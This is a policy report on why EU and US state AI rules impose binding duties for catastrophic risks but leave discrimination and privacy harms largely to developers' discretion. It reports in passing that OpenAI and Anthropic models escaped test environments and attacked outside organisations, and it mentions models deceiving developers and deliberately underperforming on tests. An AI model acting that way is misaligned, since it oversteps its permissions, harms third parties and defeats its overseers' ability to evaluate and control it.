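# Why catastrophic AI risks get binding rules while harms to rights are often left voluntary

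## The two kinds of harm and what makes a rule binding

Governments that regulate AI decide which harms developers must prevent and which are left to developers' judgement. For the most capable models, the strictest duties so far mostly concern catastrophic risks, which are dangers of mass death or very large damage, usually through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Rights harms are injuries to legally protected interests such as equal treatment, privacy, free expression or sexual dignity. These are mostly left to the developer's discretion, to rules about particular uses of AI, or to general law.

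The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models (the Code), for example, is stricter about biological weapons than about discrimination. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Developers may sign it to show that they comply with the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the EU's main law on AI. General-purpose models can do many tasks, and companies can build them into many products. Under the Code's safety chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company with one of the most advanced models must assess whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The chapter gives non-discrimination only as one of the examples to draw on when the company lists possible risks. It also counts discriminatory bias among the model tendencies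 that could be a source of systemic risk, the Act's term for a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The company then decides whether discrimination by its model is a systemic risk. If it decides that it is not, the chapter requires no further work on it.

This arrangement was a compromise. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), there was considerable tension during drafting over whether systemic risk should mean mainly extreme dangers or should cover fundamental rights equally.

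### What the two terms cover

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, precisely defines catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, gives the threshold as a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

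Size alone therefore does not make a harm catastrophic under California's definition. If a model screened out a million job applicants because of their ethnicity, the harm would not qualify, because biased selection is not one of the listed forms and the injuries would occur one by one, not in a single incident.

Rights harms have no such threshold. A bank that refuses even one woman a loan because of her sex has already harmed her, and a court can rule on her case. With AI, people often worry about repetition, since one model can make the same unfair decision in thousands of offices.

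In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) similarly distinguish "social harms", such as bias, surveillance and economic loss, from "catastrophic" ones, such as large-scale terrorism. Their category of social harms is broader than harms to rights, because people can lose income to automation without anyone breaking a legal duty to them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also think researchers should stop using the distinction between social and catastrophic harms to define the field, and should count work against either kind as AI safety.

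Some harms, such as election manipulation, are of both kinds. Every signatory of the Code's safety chapter must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and "harmful manipulation", which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The chapter's definition mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights. A voter deceived by a manipulation campaign suffers a rights harm, but the Code treats the campaign as a large-scale danger to society.

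Sexual deepfakes, which are fake or altered sexual images of real people, first harm individuals. Each image injures one person's dignity and privacy. The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told the chamber that deepfake pornography websites had targeted 60 of its members. Most of the images showed women. If such attacks keep women out of politics, they also harm democracy.

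### Degrees of bindingness

A duty is binding when an authority can enforce it with a penalty. A binding duty may require a developer to do anything from writing a paragraph to withdrawing a product. The following scale runs from the weakest commitment to the strongest.

1. Company promise. A developer publishes a company safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when they appear. Unless some law attaches to the document, the developer can rewrite it at will.

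2. Promise enforceable once published. SB 53 works this way. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) notes. The statute lists the topics that the framework must address, but the developer sets its own thresholds and chooses its own safeguards.

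3. Duty to consider. The developer must look at a harm and form a view, and the view may be that nothing needs doing. Discrimination and privacy have this status in the Code.

4. Duty to assess. The developer must investigate a harm whatever it expects to find. For biological weapons, a signatory of the Code writes scenarios of how the harm could come about, tests the model, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be.

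5. Duty to mitigate. The developer must bring the risk down to an acceptable level or hold the model back. The Code allows a signatory to proceed only if the systemic risks it has identified are acceptable, and otherwise requires it to add safeguards and, where necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The signatory writes and justifies the criteria for "acceptable" itself.

6. Outright ban. The law forbids the practice. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, among them social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases.

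A ban can work much like a duty to mitigate, as the AI Act's newest ban does for makers of general image generators. The ban, on AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It forbids outright any app whose intended purpose is to undress identifiable people in photographs without their explicit consent. But under the amending regulation, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the maker of a general image generator breaks the ban only if the forbidden output is a foreseeable and reproducible result that takes no significant technical modification, and the system also lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

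Signing the Code is voluntary, and its force comes from Article 55 of the AI Act. As quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), Article 55 obliges the provider of a model with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". A company that refuses to sign still has this duty, which extends to systemic risks to fundamental rights, but can meet it by other means. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to a proviso in the Code reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The Commission's powers to demand information and order recalls date from 2 August 2026, according to the Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code describes in detail how to meet the Article 55 duty, but the detail is much firmer for four risks than for the rest.

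### Whom a rule binds, and when

The AI Act separates providers from deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work, as an employer does with software that ranks job applications. One organisation can be both, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) tells such a company to complete the questionnaire once for each role.

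Rules on catastrophic risk usually bind the provider of the model, while many rules on rights bind organisations further down the supply chain. The EU AI Act classes systems in sensitive fields such as hiring, credit and education as high-risk and attaches specific duties to them. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, describes a duty on deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before a public authority uses it, or before anyone uses it to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices. The developer of a general-purpose model used in a credit system does not have to make that assessment. The rules for model developers therefore give rights almost no protection, but the Act places many duties to protect them on other organisations.

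The Code requires a full assessment before a model reaches the market, while anti-discrimination law mostly relies on people to sue after they discover they have been treated unequally. Prior assessment makes most sense where the harm would be too large to repair, but waiting for a claim can leave discrimination unchallenged. The Commission notes in its overview that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so an applicant may never learn that they had grounds to complain.

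A duty can also be written into law before it applies. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the EU's 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside products. The Commission can already enforce the systemic-risk rules.

### How the two concerns grew apart

Research on unfair algorithms became a recognisable field in the 2010s and dealt with systems already in use. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classified a person's sex from a photograph and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. That year researchers in computing, law and the social sciences held the first meeting of what became the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

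Early proposals for AI law took up these concerns. The European Commission set out a plan for regulation in February 2020, after its expert group pointed to gaps in existing law and civil society groups called for mandatory rules. Its draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI by use. It banned a few practices, imposed duties on high-risk uses, and had no separate regime for general-purpose models. The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. One of its five principles was protection from algorithmic discrimination, but none of the principles was legally binding.

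A smaller community had meanwhile worked on the danger that very capable systems might pursue goals that conflict with human ones. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the argument widely known. Harding and Kirk-Giannini trace how this community came to use "AI safety" mainly for catastrophic risks from future systems, though many of its definitions covered any harm from AI. They quote Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who in a 2023 paper described the two sides as "distinct research communities" that disagreed about what counts as good evidence and how soon the harms would come.

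Political attention shifted toward catastrophic risks in 2023, after ChatGPT had made general-purpose models familiar to the public. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September. On 1 and 2 November the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI. The declaration mentioned fairness, bias and privacy, but singled out the most capable models for their potential to cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". OpenAI published its own safety framework in December, and by the end of the year the EU's negotiators had agreed to add rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk to a law originally drafted around a list of AI uses.

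### Possible explanations and the evidence for them

Four explanations could account for the way the rules have come to sort these harms:

- Measurability: developers and regulators can test a model for dangerous capabilities more reliably than they can test it for injuries to rights, so hard duties attach to what they can test.
- Acceptability to industry: AI companies were willing to live with duties on catastrophic risk and fought duties on rights.
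- Coalition politics: the people who wanted rules on catastrophic risk had better organisation, better access or broader alliances than those who wanted rules on rights.
- Copying: lawmakers took over the risk categories that companies already used in their safety frameworks.

More than one of these explanations can be true. A company may accept a duty because it already runs the tests, and it may run the tests because good ones exist. The same fact can then support three explanations at once, so it is important to know what each kind of evidence can establish.

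Legal and company texts establish what the rules require and which document came first, but they are weaker evidence of motive. The opening findings of SB 53 record that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. California's legislators therefore knew of the practice and meant to build on it, but the finding doesn't show whether they would have chosen other risks if the companies had done so.

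Successive drafts can show when a duty was weakened and what comments had arrived before then. The drafters may have responded to outside pressure, or they may have changed their minds about the law. Lobbying records help a little in distinguishing these explanations, since they show what companies asked for and sometimes what they spent. But a request that matches the result doesn't prove influence, because lobbyists also ask for things they expect to get anyway.

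Measurement studies bear directly on the first explanation. If tests for bias were as sound as tests for weapons knowledge, differences in measurability could not explain the difference in law, though a mistaken belief that bias is harder to measure still might. Surveys and votes can show how much support each kind of rule had, but they are less informative about a technical appendix that few voters have heard of.

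Comparing rights harms that became subject to binding rules, as sexual deepfakes did, with those that did not comes closest to showing what causes the difference. The cause may be better tests, less resistance from companies, or a stronger coalition, but such cases are few and usually differ in several ways at once. Counts of published research can be used to examine a separate question, whether the way the law sorts harms changes what researchers study. The main rival explanation there is money, since funders had their own priorities before any of these laws existed.

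## What the EU code and the frontier laws require

The EU's AI Act treats catastrophic risks and risks to fundamental rights alike. The Code introduces the distinction by requiring every signatory to address four risks and leaving signatories to classify the rest. In the United States, three state laws on the most advanced models cover only catastrophic risk.

### What the AI Act requires of every provider

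The Act defines systemic risk in Article 3(65), which *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) reprints alongside the rules of the safety chapter. A risk must meet three conditions. It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, due either to the models' reach or to actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the developer to the companies that build products on the model. Fundamental rights appear in the same list as public security, and the definition gives neither more weight.

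Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

Gil Gasiola (2025) explains in *The GPAI Code of Practice* that the Act uses different tests for AI systems and models. A system counts as high-risk mainly because its use is on a list of sensitive uses, while a model's systemic risk depends on the scale of its possible effects. Discrimination by AI is hard to place under these tests because most of it happens in a particular use, such as hiring, and a model developer can answer that the employer is responsible.

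Recital 110 of the Act, however, mentions harmful bias and discrimination alongside chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. Recitals guide courts but impose no duties of their own. Still, a provider would struggle to argue that discrimination can never be a systemic risk. It could still argue that the bias in its own model fails one of the three conditions. The first is the most promising, because small and cheap models discriminate too, so bias may not be specific to high-impact capabilities. The Act does not settle whether this argument succeeds. A critic could reply that employers would let only a very capable model read applications unaided, and that the bias does large-scale damage because of that capability.

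### What signing the Code changes

Article 55 also doesn't explain how a company should work out which risks are systemic. The Code's safety chapter does.

Companies that sign the code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission lists 21 signatories, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Most of the smaller signatories have no model in the systemic-risk class, so the safety chapter matters to only a few of them. Gil Gasiola reports that the Commission also informally offered signatories a year's grace. During that year, the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, would treat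 signatories that fell short as acting in good faith.

A company that does not sign the EU code has the same formal duty for biological weapons as for discrimination. It must assess and mitigate either one if it is a systemic risk.

### Two routes to an identified risk

Under Measure 2.1 of the safety chapter, a signatory identifies the systemic risks it must then analyse. A risk can get onto this list in two ways.

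Point (2) of the measure puts four specified systemic risks on every signatory's list. Samwald and colleagues define them in Appendix 1.4:

- CBRN: enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for instance by making it much easier for malicious people to get or use them.
- Loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: enabling large and sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
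- Harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among high-stakes decision-makers.

A signatory has to identify all four even if its model is poor at biology and hopeless at hacking.

Point (1) covers everything else and has three steps. The signatory first lists the risks that could come from its model and could be systemic. It works from five types in Appendix 1.1, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix adds examples that signatories "will draw upon", including non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, the environment, democratic processes, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent. The signatory must also take into account published research, what it knows about its own and similar models,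 past incidents, and relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel.

The signatory next analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list. Appendix 1.2 gives three essential characteristics, which repeat the conditions in Article 3(65), and six contributing ones. A risk is more likely to count as systemic if it:

- grows with the model's capabilities;
- grows with the model's reach;
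- can materialise fast;
- can set off other risks;
- is hard or impossible to reverse;
- can come from a small number of people or events.

In the third step the signatory decides, on the basis of this analysis, which of the listed risks are systemic.

The six contributing characteristics fit an engineered pandemic, which has nearly all of them, much better than a biased hiring tool. The harm from bias clearly grows with reach, and a person shut out of a profession for years may never recover the loss. But it usually builds up through many ordinary decisions by people who don't intend to do damage. None of the six is required, so a signatory could class bias as a systemic risk because of its reach alone, if bias also met the three essential conditions.

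Appendix 1.3, which lists sources of systemic risk, also addresses rights. The sources include discriminatory bias, "lawlessness", which covers a model acting without reasonable regard for people's legally protected interests, and capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". A source can contribute to any systemic risk, including the compulsory ones. The definition of harmful manipulation mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, so any signatory whose model was especially good at deceiving voters of one ethnic group would have to examine that as part of manipulation.

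### One model with a biological problem and a bias problem

Suppose a signatory is preparing to release a model that it knows has two problems. It can guide someone with basic training through growing a dangerous pathogen, and it scores job applications lower when the applicant's name suggests a certain ethnic origin.

At the identification step, the company must treat the biological problem as a systemic risk, because CBRN is a specified risk. It must also consider the bias result when it compiles its list of risks, and then judge whether the bias is specific to high-impact capabilities, significant for the EU market and able to spread at scale. The company has more discretion in this judgment than anywhere else in the procedure. If it concludes that the bias is not a systemic risk, it need not write scenarios, run tests, set acceptance criteria or add safeguards for it.

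A company that signs the code must account to some extent for its decision to leave a risk out. The Model Report, which it gives the AI Office when it releases a model, must describe how it looked for risks of the five types. The company must also keep track of its key decisions and produce the evidence if the AI Office asks. But the chapter expressly requires a justification only for the systemic risks the company identified, not for those it left out.

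The order of the steps also favours companies that have not tested for a risk, because the chapter's rules on rigorous testing apply to risks that a signatory has already identified. A company that had never tested its model for bias would have to consider published research and problems in similar models, but Measure 2.1 does not expressly require it to run its own test before ruling bias out.

For the pathogen, the company must write scenarios describing how the harm could come about, such as a small group using the model to get past a laboratory step it had failed at. The company chooses the number of scenarios and their detail, as long as they are "appropriate". If it has classed the bias as systemic, it must write scenarios for that too. In one, thousands of employers might buy screening software built on the same model and all turn away the same applicants.

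**Evaluation.** The company must test for biological risk with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing that could reveal unexpected behaviour. Its testers must draw out the model's full abilities and guard against it deliberately underperforming. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most risks. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process or the company searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

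All of this would also apply to the bias once the company had identified it as systemic. Some of the rules suit bias badly. For example, testers must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, but bias can do harm without a malicious user. The rule that tests should match how customers are expected to use the model fits better, and would mean testing the model inside realistic hiring software. The company must then estimate how probable and how severe each harm is, and can give either estimate as a verbal rating such as "moderate".

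The rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable differ even for a risk the company has classed as systemic. For the pathogen, the company must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A lower tier might be help no better than a textbook's, and a higher tier might be help that lets a novice do a specialist's work. For the bias, the company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, and the chapter does not require those criteria to be measurable. The company could set a maximum gap between the scores of different ethnic groups, or it could use only a verbal standard.

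The company writes its own criteria in both cases, adds a safety margin and justifies the result to the AI Office. So even for biological risk, which it can't leave out, the company makes the first judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

**Mitigation.** If either risk is unacceptable, the company must not go ahead until it has fixed the problem and repeated the assessment. Its safeguards must be appropriate and withstand attempts to get round them. Samwald and colleagues' examples include filtering training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests, and restricting access to vetted users. These suit the pathogen risk well. To address the bias, the company could change the training data or retrain the model's behaviour, but teaching the model to refuse would help only if it refused to assess job applicants at all.

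**Incidents after release.** If a company learns that its model has led, directly or indirectly, to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, it must send the AI Office an initial report within 15 days. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A company that had decided its model's bias was not systemic would still have to report an employer's breach of equality law once it knew the model had contributed. But the company may struggle to find out, because the employer has little reason to tell it.

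### Why "voluntary" is too strong

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a signatory must consider risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination and loss of privacy, and must assess and mitigate those it classes as systemic. It's therefore misleading to say that the Code leaves these harms to voluntary action. The signatory has discretion over which risks it classes as systemic, but its duties for those risks are nearly the same as for biological weapons, apart from looser acceptance criteria.

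The European Commission describes the Code as a "voluntary tool" on its web page, while its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains what the measures on internal responsibility "require" of providers. Both descriptions are accurate, because a company chooses whether to sign, and the AI Office can then compare its conduct with what it signed.

This discretion has some limits. The chapter directs signatories to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith where it is unclear, in light of the Act's definition of systemic risk, and to take precaution seriously where the science is incomplete. Because following the Code does not prove compliance with the Act, the AI Office could in principle find that a model's bias was plainly a systemic risk and that the signatory breached Article 55 by ignoring it.

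In practice the company has a strong reason not to class bias as systemic. If it does, it faces outside evaluators and written criteria, and may have to hold back a product. Leaving bias out takes only a few lines in a report that the public may see only in summary. Critics are wrong that the text makes these duties voluntary, but companies may well treat them that way.

### Enforcement since August 2026

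On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained new powers over model providers, including the power to run its own evaluations and request access to models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) described these powers a few days before they took effect. Under Article 101 of the Act, a fine can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that was to use these powers had 36 staff.

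The Commission first used them that month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had demanded information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright from leading developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies.

By October the office was asking about particular incidents. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had said that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a report by the broadcaster Euronews, says the office sent both companies formal requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests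 covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. In November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their risk assessments, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

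Legal experts doubt that the Act covers these cases, because it exempts research and both breaches happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If the experts are right, the duties on loss of control and cyber offence would not apply to the incidents that have tested them most severely so far.

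None of the reported requests concerns discrimination, privacy or free expression. Copyright is a partial exception. It is also a legally protected interest, though debates about AI and rights usually treat it separately. Article 53 of the AI Act imposes a copyright duty that applies to every general-purpose model, not only the most capable. The Commission published a draft template in the autumn for assessing effects on fundamental rights, but Uuk notes that it is for certain deployers of high-risk systems, who must use it from December 2027.

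The lack of action on rights is weak evidence about the Commission's priorities. The powers are four months old, the office is small, and AI agents breaking into other companies would have come first under almost any priorities. But because the office hasn't acted on rights, nobody yet knows how much discretion it will allow a signatory that leaves discrimination off its list.

Verification is a problem for both kinds of risk. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups and researchers such as Stuart Russell warned EU leaders that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. For risks to rights, the EU would also need to check companies' decisions not to test.

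### California's SB 53

American states have written their own laws for the most advanced models, but none has an open list of risks like the Code's. The first was California's SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill the year before, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

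The law applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The statute's definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in AGORA, sets thresholds for casualties and damage, lists three forms of incident, and makes exceptions. It excludes risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving the model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

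The definition is narrower than the Code's four compulsory risks in two important ways. It omits mass manipulation, and its cyberattack clause covers attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, whereas the Code also covers models that make human hackers more dangerous.

A large developer must publish its framework and, before releasing a new model, a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. Employees who assess critical safety incidents are protected from retaliation if they report a serious danger.

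The law's incident reporting is much narrower than the Code's. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents are:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
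- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A developer would not have to report to California that its model had broken out of a test and hacked another company, as long as the incident hurt no one, caused no catastrophic damage and did not involve that kind of deception. The Code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days. It also requires them to report breaches of fundamental-rights law, which California does not.

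Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

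### New York and Illinois

Amendments brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, close to California's SB 53. Illinois then became the third state with such a law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three use the same core template, and that the Illinois definitions, thresholds and structure closely track those of the other two. The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

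Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Starting in 2028, it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have a yearly audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says this requirement has no equivalent in California or New York.

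Under the Senate-passed text, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied, where it departed from the rules and how good its internal controls are. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. This partly answers the complaint about California's law, because the company is no longer the only judge of whether it kept its promises. But the auditor checks compliance with the act, which still lets the developer set its own risk thresholds, so an audit could find that a company complied by following a weak framework.

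Illinois also allows less time for reporting. The same text gives developers 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe a critical safety incident has occurred. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins.

These duties don't cover discrimination or privacy. The state laws leave existing protections in place, and the duties in California's SB 53 expressly add to those in other laws, so an employer or developer can still be liable under civil rights law for a biased model. SB 53 overrides only local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the Illinois act takes AI regulation away from local governments more generally. Although the Illinois act is about catastrophic risk, it might therefore prevent a city from passing its own rule against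 biased hiring software.

For each kind of harm, the EU and state rules for model developers impose these duties:

| Harm | AI Act, Article 55: every provider of a model with systemic risk | The Code: signatories | California, New York and Illinois: large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Assess and mitigate if systemic | Assess and mitigate, with measurable tiers | Publish and follow a framework |
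| Large cyberattacks | Assess and mitigate if systemic | Assess and mitigate, with measurable tiers | Publish and follow a framework, for attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Assess and mitigate if systemic | Assess and mitigate, with measurable tiers | Publish and follow a framework |
| Mass manipulation | Assess and mitigate if systemic | Assess and mitigate, with measurable tiers | No duty |
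| Discrimination, privacy loss and harm to free expression | Assess and mitigate if systemic | Consider; assess and mitigate if the signatory classes the risk as systemic; report breaches of fundamental-rights law | No duty |
| Sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | Assess and mitigate if systemic; a separate ban covers some systems | Consider; assess and mitigate if the signatory classes the risk as systemic; report breaches of fundamental-rights law | No duty |

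## What company safety policies cover, and how their categories entered law

Under the state laws on frontier models, large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, so their contents affect what regulators can enforce. Most of the big developers' frameworks set capability thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control, but none for discrimination, loss of privacy or harm to free expression.

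### Which harms have a threshold

A capability threshold works as an if-then promise. If a model becomes able to do a certain dangerous thing, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back. Six leading developers have made such promises:

| Company and version | Harms with a threshold | What the company undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Maintain its safeguards against weapons misuse; publish risk reports every three to six months |
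| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Add safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" |
| Google, April 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research and loss of control | Release only after an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Withhold release at the "high" level; stop development at "critical" |
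| Microsoft, February 2025 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Reduce a high or critical risk before release, or pause |
| xAI, August 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | Release only if the model stays within set limits on tests, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets some quite specific thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to design a new weapon, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace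 of AI progress.

Crossing a threshold doesn't always stop a release. Early versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Since February 2026, Anthropic has firmly committed to delay its most capable models only when it is clearly ahead of its competitors or when all of them have strong safety measures that it hasn't matched. It argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company judge that a release adds little risk if a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards.

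Still, thresholds force companies to make a decision and explain it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. The following month, Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now.

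The frameworks leave much unspecified, even for the harms they cover. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks outside their predefined categories, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is still unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53.

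### How companies choose the harms

Meta made its rule for choosing harms explicit. Under its February 2025 framework, an outcome had to meet four criteria:

- Plausible: Meta could describe how the model would lead to the outcome, and could simulate the scenario.
- Catastrophic: the effects would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: people could not already bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, without generative AI.
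- Instantaneous or irremediable: the damage would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly repair it.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) used very similar criteria. The harm had to be "severe", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The risk also had to be measurable. So at least one company chose harms partly by whether their risk could be measured, whether or not rights harms are harder to measure.

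Harm from biased hiring software is plausible, but it probably would not meet Meta's other criteria. It builds up gradually, and courts can order compensation. Employers also discriminated long before generative AI, although a single model screening applicants for thousands of employers would be new in scale. The Code is less strict than Meta's rule because it treats speed and irreversibility as signs of a systemic risk rather than requirements.

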